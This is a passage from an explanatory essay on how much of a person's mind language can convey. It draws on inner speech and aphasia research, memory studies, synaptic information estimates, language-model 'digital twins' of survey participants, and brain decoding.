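The participants did four tasks. They memorised lists of five words, and they judged whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. In the third task, they alternately added 3 to one number and subtracted 3 from the next, sometimes without a cue showing which operation was due. In the fourth, they decided whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical. People are usually slower to tell apart two different cats than a cat and a dog, and one explanation is that the shared word "cat" interferes with the comparison.

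| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in the right place, out of five (dissimilar words) | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Correct on rhymes with different spellings, such as "drawer" and "door" | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Correct when switching between adding and subtracting without a cue | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct on silhouettes | 95.6% | 95.5% |

People with less inner speech were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but those who said they had talked aloud during the task did about as well as people with more. The small differences in the other two tasks could easily be due to chance, and seeing two silhouettes of the same kind of animal slowed both groups equally.

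The two tasks on which people with little inner speech did worse both involve words, so inner speech would be expected to matter. Their results on switching between adding and subtracting are more informative. In earlier experiments, people did worse at switching when they had to say something else at the same time, suggesting that they silently remind themselves of what comes next. People who rarely talk to themselves did not do worse at switching, so they seem to have another way to keep track.

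The study can't show what happens to someone with no inner speech at all, since many people in the lower group reported some. Nedergaard and Lupyan still proposed a name for its complete absence, anendophasia. Lind (2025) replied in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* that the pair had no compelling evidence that such people exist. According to a further commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, people with no or almost no inner speech probably exist, but researchers would have to study their experience directly to find them. People with little inner speech still have a working language network, so they are a weaker guide than people with aphasia to what a copy could do without one.

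### Carruthers and Dennett on conscious thought

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* contrasts two views of language. The communicative view is that people use language to convey thoughts they already have to others. The cognitive view is that some thoughts are partly made of language.

Peter Carruthers has defended two versions of the cognitive view. In a 2002 paper, he proposed that people use language to combine information from separate mental systems. His main evidence came from experiments in which adults lost their bearings in an oblong room with one blue wall and then had to find a hidden object. They normally combined the shape of the room with the colour of the wall, as in "left of the blue wall", but often ignored the colour when they had to repeat a stream of speech while searching. However, in a study published in 2010, people with severe aphasia could still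 combine the two kinds of information. The effort of repeating speech may have left people in the earlier experiments with less attention for the walls.

Carruthers's other claim, from *Language, Thought and Consciousness* (1996), is that when people consciously think that something is the case, their thinking consists of sentences in inner speech. This is harder to test, because the aphasia studies mostly record whether patients get the right answer. A defender could say that a patient solves a sum or plans a route unconsciously and becomes aware only of the result. Unsymbolized thinking is evidence against the claim, if people describe it accurately. Carruthers has questioned whether they do, since someone might infer what she was thinking and mistake the inference for something she experienced.

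Daniel Dennett thought that language changes the whole organisation of a mind. He argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that human consciousness is rather like a program that culture installs in the brain, largely through habits of talking to others and then to oneself. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), he suggested that minds with and without language might be too different to both be called minds. His view is compatible with everything that patients with aphasia can do, because the program was installed before their strokes. It is also a reason to be careful about generalising from adults to infants or other animals. It remains an open question whether the program would keep running in an adult's copy if the language network stopped.

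In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and her co-authors, Watumull goes further, arguing that language creates thoughts and that people use it mainly to communicate with themselves. He bases his case on aesthetics and linguistic theory, and he would need to explain how patients who have lost their language still reason well.

### Brother John

The best evidence that a wordless experience can stay in memory, even if nobody put it into words at the time, comes from a man with epilepsy. Lecours and Joanette (1980) call him Brother John in *Linguistic and Other Psychological Aspects of Paroxysmal Aphasia*. He was 50, belonged to a religious order and answered readers' letters for its magazine. About once a month, a seizure took away his language for several hours while he remained conscious. At the worst point he could not speak or write, and could not tell French, his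 own language, from a foreign one. Later he produced fluent nonsense, and towards the end he had trouble only with spelling and finding words.

His inner speech failed to the same extent as his speech aloud. After one spell he said, "I could not tell you more than I could tell myself." His case is therefore more useful for studying thought without language than that of a patient who can't move his mouth but can still describe things silently.

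One of these spells reached its height as his train arrived in a Swiss town he had never visited. He collected his suitcases, showed his ticket and found a hotel, although he could not read the signs. He held out his medical bracelet at the desk, and the clerk waved him away. At a second hotel the receptionist was kinder. He gave her his passport, open at the page with the details she needed, and went to his room. Later he got hungry and went down to the restaurant, where he pointed at a line on the menu that he hoped was a main course. The waiter brought fish, which he particularly disliked. He ate the vegetables, went back upstairs and slept. When he woke, his language had returned, and he went down and told the receptionist what had happened.

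His brain had therefore stored a detailed sequence of events while he could not put them into words, even silently, and he could describe them once his language returned. He could also use older memories during a spell. Lecours and Joanette sometimes gave him instructions weeks in advance, such as to record his speech on tape, and he carried them out even though he could not repeat them to himself.

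The Swiss episode is Brother John's own account, and no researcher was there to check it. But Lecours and Joanette examined him during other spells and found the same pattern. He could use tools and recognise people, and about three hours into one spell he got 11 of 12 written sums right. However, he occasionally uttered a stock phrase in English without noticing, and did not remember it afterwards.

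A more serious limit is that his language usually returned within hours, while the events were still fresh, and he could then put them into words and go over them. Doing so may have helped him remember them for months or years. The case therefore shows that a memory can survive for hours without words and that a person can later find words for it, but not how well such memories would last if language never came back.

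### The Wada test

Before operating for epilepsy, doctors sometimes put one side of a patient's brain to sleep by injecting a barbiturate into the artery that supplies it. They use this procedure, called the Wada test after the neurologist Juhn Wada, to find out which side controls speech and whether the other can support memory. If the drug reaches the side that controls speech, usually the left, the patient stops talking for a few minutes. Staff show the patient some objects during this time and test memory for them when the drug has worn off.

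Patients can often recognise such objects later, so the brain can store memories of them while its main language areas are not working. In a study published in 1978, Gail Risse and Michael Gazzaniga put an object in each patient's left hand while the left side of the brain was anaesthetised. The left hand sends its signals mainly to the right side. Once the patients could speak again, they could not say what they had held, but they could point to it among several objects.

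One explanation is that people can't easily describe something they stored without language. Brother John is evidence against this as a general rule, since he could describe the fish. The cases also differ because the drug silenced most of the left hemisphere, which then couldn't store the object, whereas Brother John's seizures mainly affected his language. The Wada patients may have had a memory in the right hemisphere that their speech areas couldn't access, much like people whose hemispheres have been surgically separated. If so, their failure to name the object would be better evidence of where the memory was than of whether memories need words.

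### Children and the shrinking machine

Most adults remember nothing from before the age of two or three. Perhaps they stored those early experiences without words and cannot find them with words later. Gabrielle Simcock and Harlene Hayne tested part of this idea in a 2002 study. They showed children of 27, 33 and 39 months a "Magic Shrinking Machine". A child put a toy into the machine, turned a handle and took out a smaller version of the toy. Parents reported which of the relevant words their child could already say.

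Six or twelve months later, the children had learned many more words. They could still pick out photographs of the toys and show how the machine worked. But when they talked about the game, they used only words they could already say when they played it. The researchers concluded that the children could not translate their wordless memories into language.

This fits everyday experience, but the children may simply have said too little. Small children rarely give full accounts, and they might leave out a newly learned word even if they could connect it with the memory. They are also more likely to say a word they have used for a year. The study would be more convincing if the researchers had taught a particular word after the event and then asked about the detail it described.

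In 2007, Gwynn Morris and Lynne Baker-Ward let two-year-olds operate a bubble machine that worked only with a particular colour. The children did not yet know the colour's name, and the researchers arranged for them to learn colour names afterwards. When the children came back, some could use the new word to say which colour had made the machine work, so they must have remembered the colour without its name and attached the name later. Others who had learned the word did not manage this, and the researchers called the ability "fragile but real".

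The later study shows that people can sometimes describe a memory in words they learned after the event. But it tested only one simple detail, over about two months and with help from the experimenters. A small child who remembers a whole event without words probably has much more trouble telling someone about it a year later. Adults are in a better position. Brother John already had the words for everything he saw in Switzerland and was only temporarily unable to use them.

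### When describing a memory harms it

Putting a memory into words can also make part of it harder to use. In a 1990 study by Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. When they later tried to pick him out of eight photographs, 38% of those who had described him succeeded, compared with 64% of those who had not. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

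Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a report published in 2014. When people described the robber right after the video and then waited 20 minutes before seeing the photographs, they were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than the comparison group. When they waited first and described him just before seeing the photographs, the difference was 16 points. The effect is therefore real, but smaller than the original study suggested.

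An early description had done almost no damage 20 minutes later, which suggests that words had not permanently replaced the image of the face. Describing the face may instead put people in a frame of mind where they look for features they can name, such as a big nose, when they would do better to recognise the face as a whole. Because the robber was in every set of photographs, we also can't tell whether the description changed what people remembered or only made them more reluctant to choose anyone.

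So telling her friend about the van probably did not erase the cyclist's memory of how it looked. She may rely more on the story for a while, but a copy made from a scan would include whatever her brain kept of both the story and the visual memory.

### Ballard's question about the world

Some people claim to remember thoughts from before they had any language. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James quoted Melville Ballard, a deaf man who taught at what is now Gallaudet University. As a boy, Ballard had communicated with his family by gestures. He recalled that two or three years before he began to learn written language, he had asked himself on rides through the countryside how the world came into being. James took this as evidence that abstract thought is possible without words.

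Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned Ballard's account in section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined asking Ballard whether he was sure that this was "the correct translation of your wordless thought into words". People do not normally ask someone whether he has translated his own thought correctly. If the cyclist says that she was wondering about dinner, there is no earlier version to compare her sentence with. Wittgenstein called such recollections a strange phenomenon of memory and said that he did not know what anyone could conclude from them about Ballard's past, but he did not accuse Ballard of misremembering.

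His doubt can be understood in at least two ways. The milder one is about evidence, since Ballard wrote as an educated adult and may have read the question about the world's origin back into a vague sense of wonder at the sky. The stronger one is about meaning. Someone who asks how the world began must be able to do certain things with the question, such as recognise a possible answer or reject a bad one. If nothing in the boy's behaviour could have distinguished asking this from merely staring at the clouds, it is unclear what would make Ballard's later description true.

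The milder doubt is hard to answer in Ballard's case because nobody can now check his memory. The stronger doubt has less force where behaviour shows the difference. Brother John said afterwards that he had been looking for a hotel, and he had walked into two hotels and held out his bracelet. The two-year-olds said which colour worked the machine, and the experimenters knew whether they were right. Hurlburt's participant who wondered about the pickup truck is closer to Ballard's case, because nothing she did at the time showed what she was thinking. There is therefore better evidence for wordless thoughts about things a person can point to or use than for wordless thoughts about the origin of the world.

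Ballard could also express himself in gestures, well enough to mime a story to his brothers. He may have thought about the sun and moon partly in the signs he used at home. If so, his case shows that a person can think without a spoken or written language, which is a weaker conclusion than the one James wanted to draw.

### A copy with its language switched off

Suppose that engineers emulate the cyclist's whole brain and then switch off its language network. To find the network, they could present sentences and strings of invented words to the emulation and see which areas respond more to the sentences, as researchers now do with people in brain scanners. Switching off one small area would not be enough, since damage confined to part of the network seldom causes severe or lasting problems. But the engineers could switch off the whole network and leave the areas around it running, which almost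 never happens in a stroke.

The evidence from aphasia suggests this copy would keep most of what the cyclist knew and could do. It should remember the van and brake early at the bend. It should recognise the lock-keeper, work out whether a driver was about to pull over, and take another route when it saw the towpath had flooded. If its rules for learning worked, it should also form new memories of events, as Brother John did.

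An emulation without the brain's language areas could not speak, read or understand speech, and it would have no inner speech. It would have trouble keeping in mind anything it would normally repeat to itself, such as a phone number. It probably couldn't recall names or the exact wording of a poem. Some familiar phrases might survive, since Brother John could still recite long prayers while the rest of his speech was nonsense, but his language areas were partly working by then.

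Two kinds of loss are harder to estimate. The first is the loss of memories that the cyclist had retold so often that little remained apart from the story. With the network off, the copy might recall only a few images of an event that the cyclist could have talked about for ten minutes. The story should return if the engineers switched the network back on, because they would have stopped its cells without changing the connections between them.

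The other concerns long trains of abstract thought. Lecours and Joanette were convinced that Brother John could think clearly about the situation in front of him, but less sure that he could have closed his eyes during a spell and reflected on a treatise by Thomas Aquinas. Patients with aphasia have solved logic and arithmetic problems, but they could usually look at the problem as they worked. Nobody has shown that a person without language can follow an argument for an hour with nothing to look at, or decide what she ought to have said to the driver of the van. If Carruthers was right in 1996, the copy would also have no conscious thoughts of this kind, although it might still have experiences such as seeing the canal.

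Researchers could test some of this without asking the copy to speak. They could let it choose between photographs, draw, or show what had happened, as the children did with the shrinking machine. They could also switch the network off for an afternoon, let the copy see something new, and question it as soon as its language returned, before it had time to rehearse the story as Brother John could. Unlike doctors who give the Wada test, they would know exactly which cells had been inactive.

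## Copies made only from what a person has said or recorded

A record-based copy is built only from a person's speech, writing, interviews or other records, with no brain scan. It is the opposite of an emulation of the cyclist with the language network switched off, which would keep most of her mind but couldn't talk about it. Record-based copies already exist, and researchers have compared thousands of them with the people they imitate. No one can yet make that comparison with a human emulation, so record-based copies are the best available test of how much of a mind communication can convey.

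### The diary and the missing memory

Zanichelli and colleagues use the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can learn the writer's style and opinions well enough to imitate both. Suppose the diary is the cyclist's, and she learned to ride on a neighbour's blue bicycle at seven but never wrote about it. If someone asks the model about her first bicycle, it will most likely make up a plausible answer, such as a red one she got for her birthday. An emulation would recall the blue bicycle if the scan had captured that memory, and would otherwise report that it had no such memory.

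They attribute this to an information bottleneck. A diary contains far too little information to work out the exact state of the brain that wrote it. Many different brains could have produced the same pages, including the brain of a woman who did learn to ride on a red bicycle.

Training the model to admit when the diary doesn't cover something would help, but its "I don't remember" would mean only that the diary doesn't mention her first bicycle, while an emulation's would mean that she had forgotten it. The model could also guess correctly that the bicycle was blue, if most children in her town learned on blue ones. What an answer depends on is therefore more informative than whether it is right. If she had learned on a red bicycle and kept exactly the same diary, the emulation's answer would change but the model's would not.

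People also fill gaps in their memories with plausible inventions, and a faithful emulation would too. But its inventions would come from the same processes as the original person's, so it should tend to make the mistakes that person would have made.

### Reconstructing a person from records

Chalmers is more hopeful about records. He calls rebuilding a mind from what a person left behind "reconstructive uploading". The sources might include audio and video, writings, genetic material, medical data, brain scans and other people's memories of her. He thinks it "not out of the question" that a superintelligent AI could rebuild much of a mind from these.

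His proposal requires detailed records and an AI that can use general knowledge of human brains to rule out most of the minds that could have produced those records. His most promising case combines extensive video with detailed brain images, so it goes beyond a copy made only from what a person has said or recorded. The aim is something close to a functional isomorph, his term for a system with the same fine-grained organisation as the original brain.

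What a copy made from records keeps of a person depends on what affected the records, not on what she could have said. Video would help with some things that nobody can put into words. Footage of the cyclist's rides could reveal much of how she balances, and it would show that she brakes early at the bend. But if she only glanced at the lock-keeper's green door, the footage would probably not reveal that she remembered it, even though she could have described it in a few words.

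However intelligent an AI is, it can't find out which of two possible pasts happened if both would have left exactly the same records. It can only estimate which is more likely. Chalmers could reply that a memory usually affects what a person does, and that a good enough AI would notice effects too slight for anyone else to see. That is plausible for her dislike of vans, which changes her route, but much less plausible for her memory of the colour of a door.

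### A lifetime of talk in gigabytes

Suppose that someone records everything the cyclist says for 70 years. If she speaks 13,000 words a day, which is about what recent studies with wearable recorders have found, and each word carries 10 bits of information, then

words spoken = 13,000 × 365 × 70 ≈ 332 million

information = 332 million × 10 bits ≈ 3.3 billion bits ≈ 0.4 gigabytes

Ten bits per word is a high estimate, because listeners can often guess the next word. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter, and his results suggested about one bit per letter, or five or six bits per word. But a transcript omits her tone of voice and hesitations.

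The brain's side of the comparison starts with how much a single synapse can store. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) searched a tiny piece of rat hippocampus for places where one nerve fibre made two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have had the same signals on either side, so they should be the same size if experience sets their strength precisely. The paired synapses were nearly identical in size. Spines in the sample varied in size by a factor of 60, and the differences within pairs were small enough to distinguish 26 sizes within that range. Since size is a good guide to strength, each synapse could store log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

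A human brain has very roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, which gives

10¹⁴ × 4.7 bits = 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits ≈ 59 terabytes

or about 140,000 times as much as a lifetime of talk. The 4.7 bits rest on only 17 pairs of synapses from three rats, apart from one unusual group of three. The number of synapses is also uncertain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, designed his storage estimates to allow for the wide range of counts in the literature, and a count ten times higher would make the total ten times larger.

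Newer estimates of the information stored per synapse are lower. *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, by Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, describes a newer method from the same research group, based on information theory. The Salk Institute (2024) reports their result as 24 synaptic strengths and 4.1 to 4.6 bits. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, a study of several mammals, reports 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine and attributes the difference from earlier figures for the rat hippocampus to its method of estimation.

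All these figures count how many states a synapse can be in. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that this gives only an upper bound, which an ideal observer could reach by reading every synapse directly. A network retrieves its memories through the firing of its own cells and recovers much less. In the Hopfield network, a classic model of memory in which every cell connects to every other, the limit is about 0.14 bits per synapse. Brains aren't Hopfield networks, but the figure shows how far retrieval can fall below the upper bound.

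| Basis of the estimate | Bits per synapse | Total for 10¹⁴ synapses | Multiple of a lifetime's talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 59 TB | 140,000 |
| Samavat and colleagues | 4.1–4.6 | 51–58 TB | 120,000–140,000 |
| Study of several mammals | 1.9–3.4 | 24–43 TB | 57,000–100,000 |
| Retrieval in a Hopfield network | 0.14 | 1.8 TB | 4,200 |

Even the last row overstates how much is specific to the cyclist. A large share of her synapses do the same jobs as everyone's, such as detecting edges or keeping her breathing, and builders could take these from a generic human model. Synapses also change size at random, which uses up capacity without recording anything about her life. But if, for illustration, only 1% of the 59 terabytes were both meaningful and specific to her, that would still be about 1,400 times as much data as what she said.

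However, the psychologist Thomas Landauer reached a much smaller number in 1986, when he used experiments on how quickly people learn and forget words, pictures and other material to estimate how much a person remembers. His estimate was about a billion bits, less than the 3.3 billion in the speech calculation. His tests covered material that people could recall or recognise, so they would have missed most of the skill that keeps the cyclist upright. But if he was roughly right, her speech could hold all her memories of the kind he tested. The limit would then be that she used most of her words for other things, often repeated herself, and never mentioned the blue bicycle.

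Adding everything else she did would not change the comparison much. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, found that people process about 10 bits per second when typing, playing games or solving puzzles. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 1.8 gigabytes. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task. In typing, it counts which key a person presses but not how hard. A video could pick up some of the differences the measure leaves out.

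The raw gap in storage is real, but it doesn't measure what share of a person gets into the record. To measure that share, researchers would need to know how much information about her experiences her synapses hold, and how much of that information her records also hold. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) says that no framework existed for measuring information stored in a network's connections, and develops one for simple artificial networks. Nobody has applied anything similar to a person.

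### Copies of a thousand people

Another approach is to build a copy from a limited record and see how well it predicts the person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. The participants then took several questionnaires, including the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the questionnaires and games.

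To make a copy, the team gave a language model the interview transcript and told it to answer as that person. Other copies got only demographic details, or the person's answers to other survey questions. In every case the team withheld the answer to be predicted, and it removed survey questions that closely resembled ones in the interview. The latest version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results for the General Social Survey.

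| What the prediction was based on | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The last row is a fairer target than 100%, because people don't always agree with themselves. The figure usually quoted from the study's first version is 85%, which is the copies' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. Calculated in the same way, the best copies in the table score 92%. That sounds close to a complete copy, but copies that knew only demographic details score 76% by the same method. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives a similar figure, 74%, from an intermediate version of the study. It is more informative to ask how far the record moved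 the copy from a demographic stereotype towards the person:

(72.8 − 60.4) / (79.5 − 60.4) ≈ 65%

That is impressive given that the average interview contained only 6,491 words, or about 8 kilobytes at 10 bits per word. When the team randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries also made little difference, so the copies relied mainly on facts about people's lives rather than their way of speaking.

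Participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews. For about four in ten, the model had a basis for inferring the answer from what they said. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably didn't have a supervisor at work. So a record can reveal things the person never said, if they can be inferred from what she did say and from how people generally live.

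The copies did no better on the economic games, in which people decided how much money to share or whether to trust a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies given demographic details were off by 0.27 on average, and copies given interviews and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by only 0.21, so there was something individual to predict, but two hours of interview did not provide it. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not how they act when money or their reputation is at stake.

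Three members of the team founded Simile, a company that sells this kind of simulation. A fourth owns shares in it, and a fifth founded a similar company. The team designed the study and collected the data before the companies existed, but revised the analysis afterwards. The interviews are not public, so outside researchers can't fully check how close the survey questions were to what people had already said.

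### Why a larger test found so much less

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested copies of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that in an earlier test these copies reached about 88% of the participants' own consistency but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects. Peng's team ran 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and political donations. The studies measured 164 outcomes, and 1,784 of the original participants took part.

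Peng and his co-authors scored each copy by how close its answers were to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the copy answers 6, the copy is one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833. The copies averaged 0.748, random answers scored 0.629, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Copies given only 14 demographic details scored 0.746, so hundreds of further answers raised the score by only 0.002.

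The correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers averaged 0.20, so the copies' answers accounted for only about 4% of the differences between people. Demographic details alone gave a lower correlation of 0.145. A fuller record can raise the correlation without bringing a copy's answers closer to the person's. For example, if two demographically similar people rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4, a model with only demographic details may guess 3 for both. A model with their full records may guess 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still off by one for each person.

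The two projects seem to disagree partly because they calculated correlations differently. For each person, the first version of Park's study compared her answers with her copy's across many questions. Peng and his co-authors compared people's answers to each question with their copies' answers, across many people. In the made-up example below, two people rate three statements from 1 to 7, and the model gives the same answers for both.

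| Statement | Cyclist | Neighbour | Model, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty matters | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Buses should be cheaper | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Towns should ban bicycles | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Across the questions, the model's answers correlate at 0.98 with the cyclist's and 1 with her neighbour's, but its answers to any one question don't distinguish the two women. A high correlation across questions mostly shows that the model can predict what people in general think. Peng's measure is more relevant to copying a particular person.

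That can't be the whole explanation, because records improved accuracy a great deal in Park's study and hardly at all in Peng's. The difference in tasks was probably part of the reason. The General Social Survey covers religion, family and politics, topics people had already discussed in their interviews or in answers to other questions. Many of Peng's tasks had people react to something new, such as a particular article or job advertisement. Such reactions may also be less stable, which would limit how well any copy could predict them.

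The type of record seems to matter less, since surveys worked as well as interviews for Park's copies. The choice of model may matter more. Peng's team mostly used GPT-4.1, which is much older than the model in Park's latest version. However, they also tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best average correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Nobody has yet published a test of the newest models on the same 164 outcomes. Until someone does, it seems reasonable to trust Park's figures for settled attitudes and Peng's for how someone will react to an unfamiliar situation.

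Both teams found that the copies were too rational. Peng's copies also tended to answer factual questions perfectly where people made mistakes. A person's records seldom list what she doesn't know, and a language model fills the gaps in her knowledge with its own. An emulation of the cyclist wouldn't have this problem, because it would have only her knowledge.

These tests are too easy in one way, because they mostly cover opinions and choices that people can report on a questionnaire. Neither team checked whether a copy could supply a memory the person had never mentioned, such as the colour of a bicycle, and nobody would expect it to.

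### What people born blind know about colour

Sensory knowledge is a harder test of language than opinions are. People born blind are the closest real equivalent to Mary, although they have heard sighted people talk about colour all their lives. If words conveyed nothing about colour, people born blind should know nothing about it.

In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked people born blind and sighted people about the colours of objects. The blind participants were less likely to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red, but the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars. Their explanations were also similar, as were their predictions about invented objects that nobody had described to them.

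In an earlier study, *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), twenty people born blind sorted animals by features such as shape, skin texture and colour. They largely agreed with sighted people about shape and texture and disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If the blind participants had mainly been remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. They seem instead to have inferred how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, which would tell them that a bird has feathers but not whether it is pink.

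Language therefore seems to convey the general structure of a sensory subject better than its arbitrary details. This is a problem for copying a person, because much of what distinguishes one person from another is arbitrary detail. A record-based copy of the cyclist could explain why lock-keepers might paint their doors and why paint fades in the sun, but it couldn't infer that this particular door was green.

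Blind and sighted people also store some of this knowledge differently. In a 2020 study, Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues scanned both groups while they thought about the colours of fruit and vegetables. A region in the left temporal lobe held information about these colours in both groups, but regions involved in seeing colour held it only in the sighted group. A blind person and a sighted person can therefore give the same answer about a tomato's colour from partly different brain states. A copy that matched the answer might not match the brain state, whereas a scan of a sighted person could capture both kinds of knowledge.

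### What language models recover of the senses

A language model learns from an even narrower source than a blind person, who can feel a banana's weight and smell it. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (2025), by Qihui Xu, Ping Li and colleagues, compares human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings cover qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others cover how much people experience it through each sense, or which parts of the body they use to act on it.

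The models matched people best on qualities that don't depend on the senses or movement, less well on sensory qualities, and worst on qualities related to movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features, which suggests that the missing information wasn't in the text, or at least that the models hadn't extracted it.

The models in the study, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones might do better. Rating how much "pedal" involves the feet also differs greatly from knowing how to pedal, so even perfect ratings would show only that a model had learned what people say about movement. Because the human ratings were averages over many people, the study can't show how much of one person's sensory life gets into her own words.

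### Widening the channel

People convey different things when they speak than when they type. *Fabla*, a study of an app for recording spoken diaries, found that spoken entries were on average over 300 words longer than typed ones. A larger share of their words was about thinking and other people, and a smaller share was about emotions and the past. A copy made from someone's voice notes would therefore start from a somewhat different description of that person than a copy made from their typed diary.

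Brain recordings may be able to capture thoughts that a person hasn't spoken or written down. In 2025, Erin Kunz and colleagues published *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, a study of four people who had severe difficulty speaking because of a stroke or motor neurone disease. Each had tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, which helps control speech. A computer could decode sentences as the participants silently imagined saying them. It got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and between 26% and 54% with a vocabulary of 125,000.

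The researchers had asked people to imagine most of these sentences. The team could also detect some number words when participants counted shapes on a screen without being told to use inner speech. But when participants thought freely in response to open-ended questions, the decoder produced mostly nonsense. Participants could lock the decoder with an imagined password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time, so they had some control over what it passed on.

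Even a perfect decoder of inner speech would miss most of a person's thinking, since most of the moments Hurlburt's group sampled contained no inner speech.

Tomoyasu Horikawa's *Mind captioning* (2025) describes a method for generating text from brain activity without the person using words. Six people watched more than 2,000 short silent videos in a brain scanner. A language model converted captions of each video, written by other people, into lists of numbers representing their meaning. Horikawa trained a program to predict those numbers from the viewers' brain activity. Given new brain activity, a second language model started with a meaningless string and repeatedly swapped words, keeping the changes that brought the text closer to the predicted meaning, until it had a full sentence.

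Someone using these sentences to pick the right video from 100 would have been correct about half the time, compared with 1% by chance. When people later recalled videos from memory, the highest accuracy was nearly 40%. The method still worked when Horikawa left out the brain's language areas, so it did not rely only on descriptions that people were silently giving themselves. It could help someone with severe aphasia convey what she can't express in speech.

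The amounts of information are still small. If the wrong guesses are spread evenly over the other 99 videos, choosing correctly half the time conveys

log₂ 100 − 1 − ½ log₂ 99 ≈ 2.3 bits

and choosing correctly 40% of the time conveys 1.7 bits. The full sentences may contain more, but some of their detail comes from the language model's sense of what usually happens in a scene. The method also needs many hours in a scanner and a person who cooperates.

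Better equipment may not make deliberate communication much faster. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, an article about Zheng and Meister's work, suggests that people would send messages through a neural interface at the same 10 bits per second as through a keyboard, because they can't think any faster. That seems right for messages someone composes, but it needn't apply to a decoder that reads visual activity directly, since the person doesn't have to choose each detail before the decoder can detect it.

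If Horikawa's method worked on the cyclist's memory of the lock-keeper's door, it would produce something like "a green door beside a canal", which would lose as much of the shade as her own description does. Other researchers have reconstructed images from brain scans, and an image could preserve more of the colour. But all these decoders read brain activity, so they can detect the memory of the door only when she recalls it. While she is thinking about dinner, her memory of the blue bicycle she learned on is stored only in the structure of her brain, which these decoders can't read.

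## Whether a mind can be split into a part that reports and a part that cannot

Recording the cyclist's speech leaves her mind as it was, but engineers with an emulation of her brain could delete some of its circuits and run the rest. They might want to keep only what she could tell someone, or only what she couldn't. Whether either is possible depends on what "splitting a mind" means, and discussions of this tend to mix three claims.

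The weakest claim is that an observer could list the contents of a mind and mark each one as reportable or unreportable. A stronger claim is that the two kinds can function separately, so that one guides what a person does while the other plays no role, or one fails while the other keeps working. The strongest is that someone could remove all the contents of one kind and the rest would still run.

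Evidence that the contents of a mind can be sorted into those a person can report and those they can't doesn't show that either group can be removed from the other. Similarly, a cook can say which ingredients of a cake are sweet but can't take the sugar out after baking it.

### Letters that people see but cannot name

Whether a person can report something in her mind depends on how and when she reports it. The cyclist can't convey the exact green of the lock-keeper's door in speech, but she could point to it on a paint chart while she looked at the door. A memory that escapes her today may come back tomorrow. For a given means of reporting and a given moment, most contents of the mind are fairly easy to sort into reportable and unreportable. Experiences that may be over before anyone can report them are harder to sort.

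In 1960, the psychologist George Sperling showed people 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. They said that they had seen all the letters, but they could name only four or five. In other trials, a high, medium or low tone sounded just after the letters vanished and told them which row to name. They then got about three of the four letters right, whichever row it was. Because they couldn't know in advance which tone would sound, they must have had about

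3 letters × 3 rows = 9 letters

available when they heard it. If the tone came a second later, the advantage had almost gone.

Ned Block, who introduced the distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness, argued in 2007 that people in this experiment experience all or nearly all of the letters in detail. Only about four letters fit into working memory, which people use to report what they saw, so on his view the experience contains more than they can access. Philosophers call this the overflow argument.

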